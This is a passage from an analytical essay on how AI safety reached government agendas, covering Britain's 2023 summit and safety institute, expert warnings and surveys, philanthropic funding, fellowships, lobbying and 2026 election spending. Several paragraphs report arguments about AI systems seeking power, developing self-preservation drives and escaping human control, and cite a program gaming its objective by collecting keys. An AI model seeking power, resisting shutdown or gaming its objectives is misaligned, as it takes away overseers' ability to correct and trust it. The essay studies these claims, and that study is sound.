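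Clifford also credited Sunak, telling the MPs about the Prime Minister's "observation" that existing systems had surprised their creators and that much more powerful ones would arrive in 2024. But Clifford had joined the science department only ten weeks before the hearing, so he may have known about the June decision only second-hand. No named witness has said who first suggested a summit.

The government also made Hogarth chair of the taskforce in June. Its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, models the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, with the same "agility and delegated authority". It puts safety research first among the taskforce's duties, so the main purpose of the £100 million had changed within two months.

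It is unclear whether Hogarth caused that change or arrived because of it. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared alongside Clifford, told the committee on 8 November that Hogarth had come in "about six months ago". That would be early May, before the Downing Street meeting, but the public announcement came after it. Mian may have been rounding, or Hogarth may have been advising informally before his appointment. If Hogarth was already advising, the case for an advocate's influence on Sunak is much stronger. Hogarth, a policy entrepreneur, went from publishing a newspaper essay to working in government within about ten weeks, but it is not known how much the essay had to do with the move.

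Other outsiders were pushing in the same direction. On 13 June the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, proposed that the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister and that the government dissolve its AI Council, an advisory committee of independent experts. According to Seger, the council held its last meeting eight days later. The interval is so short that the government had probably decided to dissolve the council before the institute proposed it.

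### What the companies had promised

Sunak told the June conference that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that meant. The team had negotiated the wording with the companies but none of the technical details.

The government first asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. If one government had a copy, others would ask for one, and there would be another copy to steal. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request. TIME reports that they privately called the request a mistake.

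Clifford, however, told MPs that the government had "not asked at this stage" for full weights, because the testing didn't need them. The two accounts are compatible if "at this stage" refers only to the agreements under negotiation in November. Otherwise, either Clifford or TIME's unnamed sources were wrong.

In the final compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests, so that their staff couldn't watch and adjust a model to pass. The testers agreed not to type in classified information, and asked about a harmless virus when they wanted to know about a dangerous one.

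### From AI safety to frontier AI

The term "AI safety" can cover both a biased recruitment program and a machine that escapes human control. By the autumn, the government had chosen the narrower subject of frontier AI. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations, describes the summit as "predominantly focused" on frontier risks.

Officials and partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute planned 24 consultation events, with ministers present at most of them. Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, fraud, discrimination and jobs, and some worried that complicated rules would favour the largest companies. The consultation cannot have set the summit's scope, because the government published its five objectives before inviting views.

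Clifford and Mian gave the committee two reasons for the choice but did not say who had made it. Clifford's reason was timing. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. In Kingdon's terms, he was using investment as an indicator.

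Mian's reason was that existing regulators could deal with discrimination or misuse of data under their current powers, while "the gap has been on the safety side". This seems to explain a good deal of the choice to focus the summit on frontier models, which let the government respond to the alarm of 2023 without reopening its March white paper. A summit on the everyday harms of AI would have raised the question of whether the regulators' powers were sufficient, and the government already held that they were.

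In October, Sunak was personally pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). He largely succeeded, since the summit concluded that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted by Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*).

### Objections

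Two days before the summit, the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, and more than a hundred other organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, accused the government of putting a "far-off apocalypse" ahead of present harms under the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruists. Paul Christiano, who advised the taskforce, had run a research team at OpenAI. Clifford's investment company had taken money from two founders of DeepMind. David Krueger, another researcher on the taskforce, had received grants from funders close to effective altruism.

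Given these connections, people around the taskforce probably took extreme risks seriously. But The Citizens has no document or witness showing that any of them proposed the frontier focus, and Sunak was already discussing existential threats in May, when the taskforce was barely a month old.

Officials replied that the critics had exaggerated. Mian called the supposed split between campaigners concerned about present harms and companies worried about extinction "massively oversold". Clifford pointed out that the summit had a session on risks to society, where government researchers showed a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. But he acknowledged that the summit's focus was "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that countries still disagreed over whether bias was a safety issue at all.

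### The institute

On 26 October Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute in a gloomy speech. The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him. Gill (2023) was kinder in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. He thought Sunak deserved credit for attempting to lead, although the guest list was narrow and Britain had not finished working out its own rules.

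The institute could start quickly because it was the taskforce under a new name. Hogarth stayed as chair. He already had an advisory board that included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and he had spent months recruiting from universities and companies. The initial £100 million covered two financial years, and the government promised to continue that level of funding until the end of the decade. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the institute was up and running, Mian said that in many ways it was fully up and running, but that he would not call it fully operational.

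He gave three reasons for having it. Companies in a hurry to sell a product should not be the only ones testing it, they should not be "marking their own homework" (a phrase he borrowed from Sunak), and the science of testing was so new that it needed public money. All three reasons support government testing of advanced models, which specialists had been proposing before 2023. The policy stream therefore supplied an existing proposal, as the framework would predict. By now, the people who connected this proposal to the problem were mostly insiders, namely Hogarth, Mian's officials and the Prime Minister.

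### No bill

In August the House of Commons committee had asked for a "tightly-focused" AI bill in the King's Speech, in which the government lists its plans for legislation. The November speech contained only a minor reference to AI. Sunak had already explained why in October, when he asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member of the committee, put the question to Mian, who answered that regulators had not shown they lacked powers. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, was unimpressed and noted that the Biden administration was already giving its agencies detailed instructions on uses of AI such as tenant screening and facial matching. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to explain their algorithms, and they had filed six reports in more than a year.

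Kingdon's distinction between an agenda and a decision fits this well, with the refinement that the outcome also depended on which solution the Prime Minister was willing to attach to the problem. AI safety was plainly on the government's agenda by June, and in the autumn one proposal, the testing institute, reached the decision agenda and passed. Ministers could create the institute with money, appointments and voluntary agreements. A law addressing the same problem would have needed a bill, time in Parliament and a minister prepared to argue for it, and Sunak had declined to be that minister.

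The change of government in 2024 did not bring binding rules on frontier AI. Labour won that year's election by a landslide after promising "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. TIME found in January 2025 that no such rules had reached Parliament, and Elliott wrote in 2026 that Keir Starmer had largely kept to the hands-off approach of Sunak, his predecessor. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week after it appeared, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights again called for AI legislation.

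The institute depends on the companies' goodwill. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". In 2026 Anthropic allowed the institute to test its model Claude Mythos, although no British law required it to. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous for general release and allowed no other body outside the United States to test it.

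## The case that AI progress and expert warnings did the work

When Sunak explained in June 2023 why AI safety mattered, he pointed to warnings from the people who had built the technology. The second explanation of AI safety's rise is that officials were indeed responding to eminent scientists' public warnings that AI might become dangerous, and to visible improvements in what AI systems could do. Advocates with prepared proposals may have influenced the details, but on this view governments would have taken up the issue of extreme risks without them.

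The best argument for this explanation is timing. Bill Joy called for a halt to research in 2000, and Schiff found hardly any mention of Hawking's and Musk's warnings in federal documents up to 2020. If advocates made much the same case for two decades and officials started listening in 2023, something else probably changed. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, because ministers could try it themselves without having to trust a forecast.

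Some officials said that AI progress had changed their own thinking. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), twelve members of that parliament, including its two lead negotiators on the AI Act, wrote that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policy-makers had expected. They had designed the Act around specific high-risk uses, but the arrival of powerful AI that anyone could use had made them "pause and reflect", and they now wanted extra rules for general-purpose systems.

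### Experts whom governments consult

One theory in political science is that experts influence governments through epistemic communities. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy-makers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

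Haas argues that governments facing a technical problem often don't know what their interests are. A state can hardly decide what it wants from an ozone treaty until someone explains what is happening to the ozone layer. The specialists who explain it also influence which options look sensible. Officials often ask for such help only after a crisis or shock, though a scientific report that makes the news can itself be the shock.

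Haas argues that these experts differ from an interest group because they would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. He also says they are "not merely policy entrepreneurs", because their shared beliefs limit the advice they will give, even when other advice would please politicians or help their careers. The second explanation therefore requires experts who meet these conditions, not just well-qualified advocates.

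Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers three years before the public warnings. He used five conditions for influence from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers.
- They have respected data, and their aims fit those of existing institutions.
- The debate is still at an early or technical stage.
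- The experts are credible and more united than their rivals.

Belfield thought AI researchers met these conditions fairly well. More than 8,000 people had signed an open letter on safe and beneficial AI in 2015, and 52 experts were advising the European Commission. But he expected the researchers' influence to shrink as the subject became less novel and more political, which looks like a good forecast of 2025. His "AI community" was very broad, however, and included campaigners against autonomous weapons and Google employees protesting against military contracts. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most researchers had applied the concept of epistemic communities too narrowly, only to groups of scientists.

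### The warnings of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. It has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, was among the first to sign. The risks described in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

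The twelve European legislators replied to the letter in April. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its "more alarmist statements", and agreed that AI needed "significant political attention". They also asked President Biden and the President of the European Commission to convene a global summit. Fox News reported that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two lead negotiators, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist". The letter got these legislators to discuss the problem but not to accept its main proposal, a pause, and no government imposed one.

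Civil servants must have finished writing Britain's white paper before the open letter attracted much attention, so the white paper was not another response to it. The letter is dated 22 March, a week before the white paper, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day that Bengio, who founded the Quebec institute, signed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) covered the letter that same day and mentioned the newly published white paper, which promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

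On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He made no formal demand of governments, but his departure mattered because he was credible. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful can sound like advertising when it comes from a company's chief executive, but it is harder to be cynical about a 75-year-old who gives up his job to say so. Hinton was presumably one of the "pioneers" Sunak had in mind six weeks later.

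The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of others signed it. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign. The clearest official response was Sunak's speech of 12 June, although his government had already mentioned existential threats in its statement of 24 May.

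In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It called for a ban on developing such systems until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, but no government has adopted the ban. Signature counts are a crude measure of support because anyone can sign, but they clearly don't determine how governments respond.

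Advocacy organisations wrote the two letters of 2023 and the statement of 2025 and collected the signatures. This is a problem for the second explanation, which has to assume that the warnings were persuasive because of the scientists' reputations and that the scientists would have spoken out without being asked. Hinton, who gave his warning in a newspaper interview, plausibly would have, but this is less clear for the several hundred people who signed a one-sentence statement that was sent to them.

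### How far the experts agree

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. That is true only if "significant" covers a very wide range of probabilities. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award also disagree with one another about the risk.

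A large survey in 2023 asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Half the respondents therefore answered 5% or less, and for the mean to reach 16.2% the other half must have averaged at least

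2 × 16.2% − 5% = 27.4%.

Field surveyed 111 experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The least worried respondents knew least about AI safety research. Field suggests that better explanations might change their minds, but people who were already worried may have read more of that research. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, so the percentages are rough.

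The dispute is also about causes, which matters more for Haas's definition than the spread of probabilities. A common argument that AI poses extreme risks is that power is useful for almost any goal, so advanced AI systems with very different goals would all seek it, and might disempower humanity in the process. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that the rest follows. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

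Thorstad argues that the known examples fall far short of this. One is a simple program that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about how a far more capable system would act with real tools.

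Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, question whether safety researchers share a project. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk alienates researchers who work on safety for other reasons and creates resistance among experts who reject predictions of existential risk. Their review leaves out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place, so it probably understates how many researchers worry about them.

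Experts may not need to agree completely, though. Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. AI researchers have common ground too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what researchers from around the world agree should be studied, and they can agree on that even if they disagree about the odds of extinction.

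*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. The definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, but the five most severe risks also included false information and the centralisation of power. If experts in 2023 held similar views, their opinion could explain why governments worried about AI but not why Britain chose to concentrate on frontier models.

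Haas anticipated that politics would tend to settle an issue when experts split into factions and the evidence is ambiguous. He also noted that politicians can use estimates of probability to justify waiting. Depending on whether they want to act, ministers can call a 5% chance of extinction intolerable or point out that the typical expert considers it unlikely.

### The International AI Safety Report

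Governments have tried to deal with this disagreement by commissioning a joint assessment. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* says Britain proposed it at the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs the about 100 experts who write it. An advisory panel represents thirty countries, including China and the United States, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. Britain's science department provides operational support. The first full edition came out in January 2025.

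The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias, and labour market disruption and environmental damage as systemic risks. It reviews the evidence but makes no policy recommendations, so governments that want different laws can still endorse it. Officials and researchers use it as a common description of the problem. Saeri and colleagues, for example, cite it as a catalogue of threats.

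In Haas's account, experts reach a shared view and governments then consult them. For the International AI Safety Report, however, governments assembled the experts and asked them to work out what they agreed on. The report came out of the Bletchley summit, so it cannot have caused AI safety's rise on government agendas in 2023. It could still help to keep AI safety there, since Haas expects experts' influence to last longer once it is built into institutions. But within two weeks of the first edition's publication, the American and British governments refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit.

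### Better models and less interest

If AI progress and expert warnings determine how much attention governments pay to AI safety, that attention should have grown throughout 2024 and early 2025. Models improved over this period. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its new model o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, averaged 12%. The scientists who had warned about AI had not retracted their warnings, and one of them, Hinton, won a Nobel Prize that October.

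Some governments nevertheless moved away from AI safety. After Trump revoked the Biden order, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Rachovitsa reports that its parent agency, NIST, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. The policy adviser Jess Whittlestone wrote in Transformer that policy-makers' interest had "waxed and waned dramatically". The reasons she suggested did not include AI becoming less capable or the evidence becoming less worrying.

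The decline was uneven and is easy to exaggerate. The American and British institutes kept working on security risks, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Some of what Britain's institute dropped from its public materials concerned unequal outcomes. When the two governments proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

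This unevenness is a problem for the second explanation. Haas recommends comparing countries, and comparing one country over time, to separate experts' influence from that of politics. All these governments could see the same models improving and read the same report, so progress and warnings cannot explain why they behaved differently. In the United States, the obvious difference is a new president. Britain is harder to explain, since Labour had been in office for seven months by the Paris summit. Rachovitsa thinks Britain was following American priorities. Progress and warnings may well have been necessary for the rise of 2023, which is difficult to imagine without ChatGPT, but they were not enough to sustain it everywhere.

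### Delay or accident

Defenders of the second explanation have two replies. One is that evidence takes time to persuade officials. New ministers have to learn the subject, and o1 looked much like any other chatbot to people who don't do olympiad mathematics. The other is that officials respond only when something visibly goes wrong. Whittlestone thought an incident, such as a high-profile failure or "a stunning new capability", might revive their interest.

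The claim that governments respond to AI progress after a delay can't be tested unless its defenders say how long the delay is. In 2023, the British government was writing about existential threats less than six months after ChatGPT's release. At that pace, o1 should have had an effect by March 2025. Perhaps a familiar technology takes longer to alarm people than a new one, but that needs separate evidence.

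If delay is the right explanation, attention should rise gradually without any particular trigger. Staff at the testing institutes and intelligence agencies should become concerned before ministers do, because they see the test results first. If officials need an accident, their attention should stay low while the test results get worse, then jump within days or weeks of an incident. The size of the jump should depend more on the incident's publicity than on what specialists learned from it.

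An accident that specialists had long expected would be the most informative case, because it would add publicity but little new knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that some prominent recent incidents had long been expected, and that researchers had known for years how to mitigate them. If ministers ignored a report's warning of such an incident but changed course after it happened, visibility probably mattered more than evidence. The incidents of 2026 are an imperfect test, however, because the models were also improving quickly that year, and ministers could have been reacting late to earlier progress.

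## The case that funders and companies chose the risks

A small group of very rich people funded much of the advocacy and expert work on extreme risks. Supporters of the third explanation of AI safety's rise, including several campaign groups and researchers who study present harms, say these donors paid for the think tanks, fellowships and research that made extreme risks look like the natural subject when officials sought advice in 2023. They add that leading AI companies were content with this, because rules about future systems would cost them less than rules about products they were already selling.

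This is compatible with advocates having used a policy window well, but it implies that donors had largely determined which advocates would be ready when it opened.

### How the field was paid for

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field's funding by Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, describes funders and the AI industry as having close ties from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up artificial general intelligence, and turned to its dangers in 2005. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced its main donor, the investor Peter Thiel, to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter.

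Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, soon gave far more than these donors. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. The grants paid for courses, conferences, academic research and new organisations. Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate the importance of this money, which let the foundation spread its strategic views through many channels. They describe the result as a project led by an elite, unlike the mass movements for the climate or animal welfare.

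The claim about donors is well supported as a description of the field but weaker as an explanation of what governments did. The same history records that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its AI policy grants after the publicity of 2023, so some of the money followed officials' attention. It also credits AI ethics researchers, who had much less of this money, with unusual success in getting their concerns into government documents.

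### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before, with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. This is legal under a 1970 act that lets non-profits pay people who work in federal offices.

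Horizon fellows worked in influential offices. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who with Josh Hawley was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees important to AI rules.

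It is less clear what the fellows worked on. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educate members of Congress. At least two of them appear in photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

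Two ethics experts objected. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. He described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

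Open Philanthropy paid the fellows and no AI company did, so Stretton's description goes too far. But the foundation had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work, and the foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated anyone involved. Even if both statements are true, Skaggs's complaint is still valid, because a senator's colleagues would want to know who was paying the senator's adviser.

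Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer them to particular offices. This is in tension with a document from August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the fellowship valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

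Zwetsloot's better argument was that Congress had too few people who understood the technology. He said offices needed their own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them, and he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Critics of Open Philanthropy agreed about the shortage. The shortage explains why offices took the fellows. It also supports the third explanation, because an office with no AI specialist will probably take whichever one comes with a salary already paid. Other programmes, such as TechCongress, also offered fellows, but Horizon had a donor who could pay for a new programme at the right moment.

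The fellowship continued after the controversy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and Good Ventures, another of the couple's foundations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Many fellows later got permanent government jobs. A person close to the institute said the fellows' opinions varied widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

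### What the companies stood to gain

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on speculative dangers would lead to the wrong policies and draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made the point about agendas directly. Congress has so little attention for technology, he said, that people feel they get one shot. (Whether extreme risks did push out other concerns is a separate question, for a later section.)

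In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the German group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp explain why companies might prefer to focus on superintelligence. An AI company loses nothing in the near term by worrying about it. If the system stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. Meanwhile, the company can point to its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid questions about the harm its products are doing now. The AI Now Institute's broader criticism concerns the power that a few technology companies have accumulated.

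Müller and Spielkamp also object to the reasoning that leads effective altruists to extreme risks in the first place. It multiplies the chance of preventing a catastrophe by the number of people who might otherwise never live. For example, if the future could contain 10 trillion people, a measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000,000 lives.

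Hardly any measure against discrimination or fraud can compete with that, even if the one-in-a-million figure is shaky. The paper accepts that future people matter but argues that the arithmetic hides guesswork and can't give proper weight to rights. This objection creates a problem for the claim about companies, because donors who believe the calculation have sufficient reason to fund work on extreme risks, even if they have no investments to protect.

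Licensing was the main test case in 2023. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench them. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems. Both could be right, because a licence required only above a high compute threshold would not affect a small company until it tried to catch up with the leaders, when it would become another obstacle. Company leaders also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

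The companies' later behaviour fits the third explanation less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill about the risks they supposedly preferred. The explanation could still hold if companies like discussing extreme risks but dislike binding rules of any kind, which may well be true. But then a company's support for a safety bill and its opposition to one would both count as evidence of capture. Showing that a company had promoted talk of extinction to keep other subjects off the agenda would require internal documents, and the critics have not produced any.

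### Corporate lobbying

In 2023 Raji could fairly describe the civil rights groups as outgunned by Open Philanthropy's network, but companies were also hiring lobbyists. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosure forms and found 1,332 people lobbying on AI in 2022 and 3,570, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, in 2025. Many lobbyists work for several clients, so the study also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies or their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. Unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind made up the rest.

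The count includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles on a form even once during the year. Intuit, which sells tax software, ranks fourth with 51 lobbyists, and presumably few of them lobbied on loss of control.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Open Philanthropy's $330 million from 2016 to 2023 averages about $40 million a year. The comparison is rough, since most of the foundation's money went to research and training, but it suggests that companies were soon spending far more than the foundation on direct persuasion.

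The AI developers' own spending is smaller but growing quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the federal lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 61% in a year. The companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. However, Meta lobbies on much besides AI.

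The subjects in the filings don't divide neatly into future and present. For Anthropic, Infobae lists a children's online safety bill, chip export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A filing gives the subject of a conversation but usually not what the lobbyist asked for, so these lists can't show which rules either company wanted.

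### The midterm committees

Not all of the money in the 2026 election was against regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, had told POGO two weeks earlier, in October, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed a few months later. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published just after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided. Public First supplied its own total.

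| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules and preemption of state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
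| Winners | 41 | 10 |

Other counts are lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million, but spending on them seems too small to explain the whole gap.

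Both sides' publicity oversimplifies Anthropic's part. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced $1 million to Amodei personally. The company gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, although such a gift can free other money for campaigning.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. According to Sledge, the networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

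The side with more money lost, and the other side gained little from winning. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The network then put most of its general election money into safe seats, Stan notes, which makes its 41 winners much less impressive than they look. A committee closely linked to the network spent $4.8 million on a competitive Senate race in South Carolina, and the candidate lost.

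These sums were also a small part of what technology billionaires spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent more than $445 million. Donors who spent this much presumably wanted many things besides an AI policy.

The election makes it hard to treat "the companies" as a single interest. OpenAI's president was paying to defeat the candidate who wrote a frontier safety law, while Anthropic's chief executive was paying to elect him.

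### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, closed in 2025 because it had run out of money. It had spoken openly about catastrophe and asked Congress for strong laws, including licences and independent audits for advanced AI. By its own count, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. If donors were simply buying attention for extreme risks, the group should have been easy to fund.

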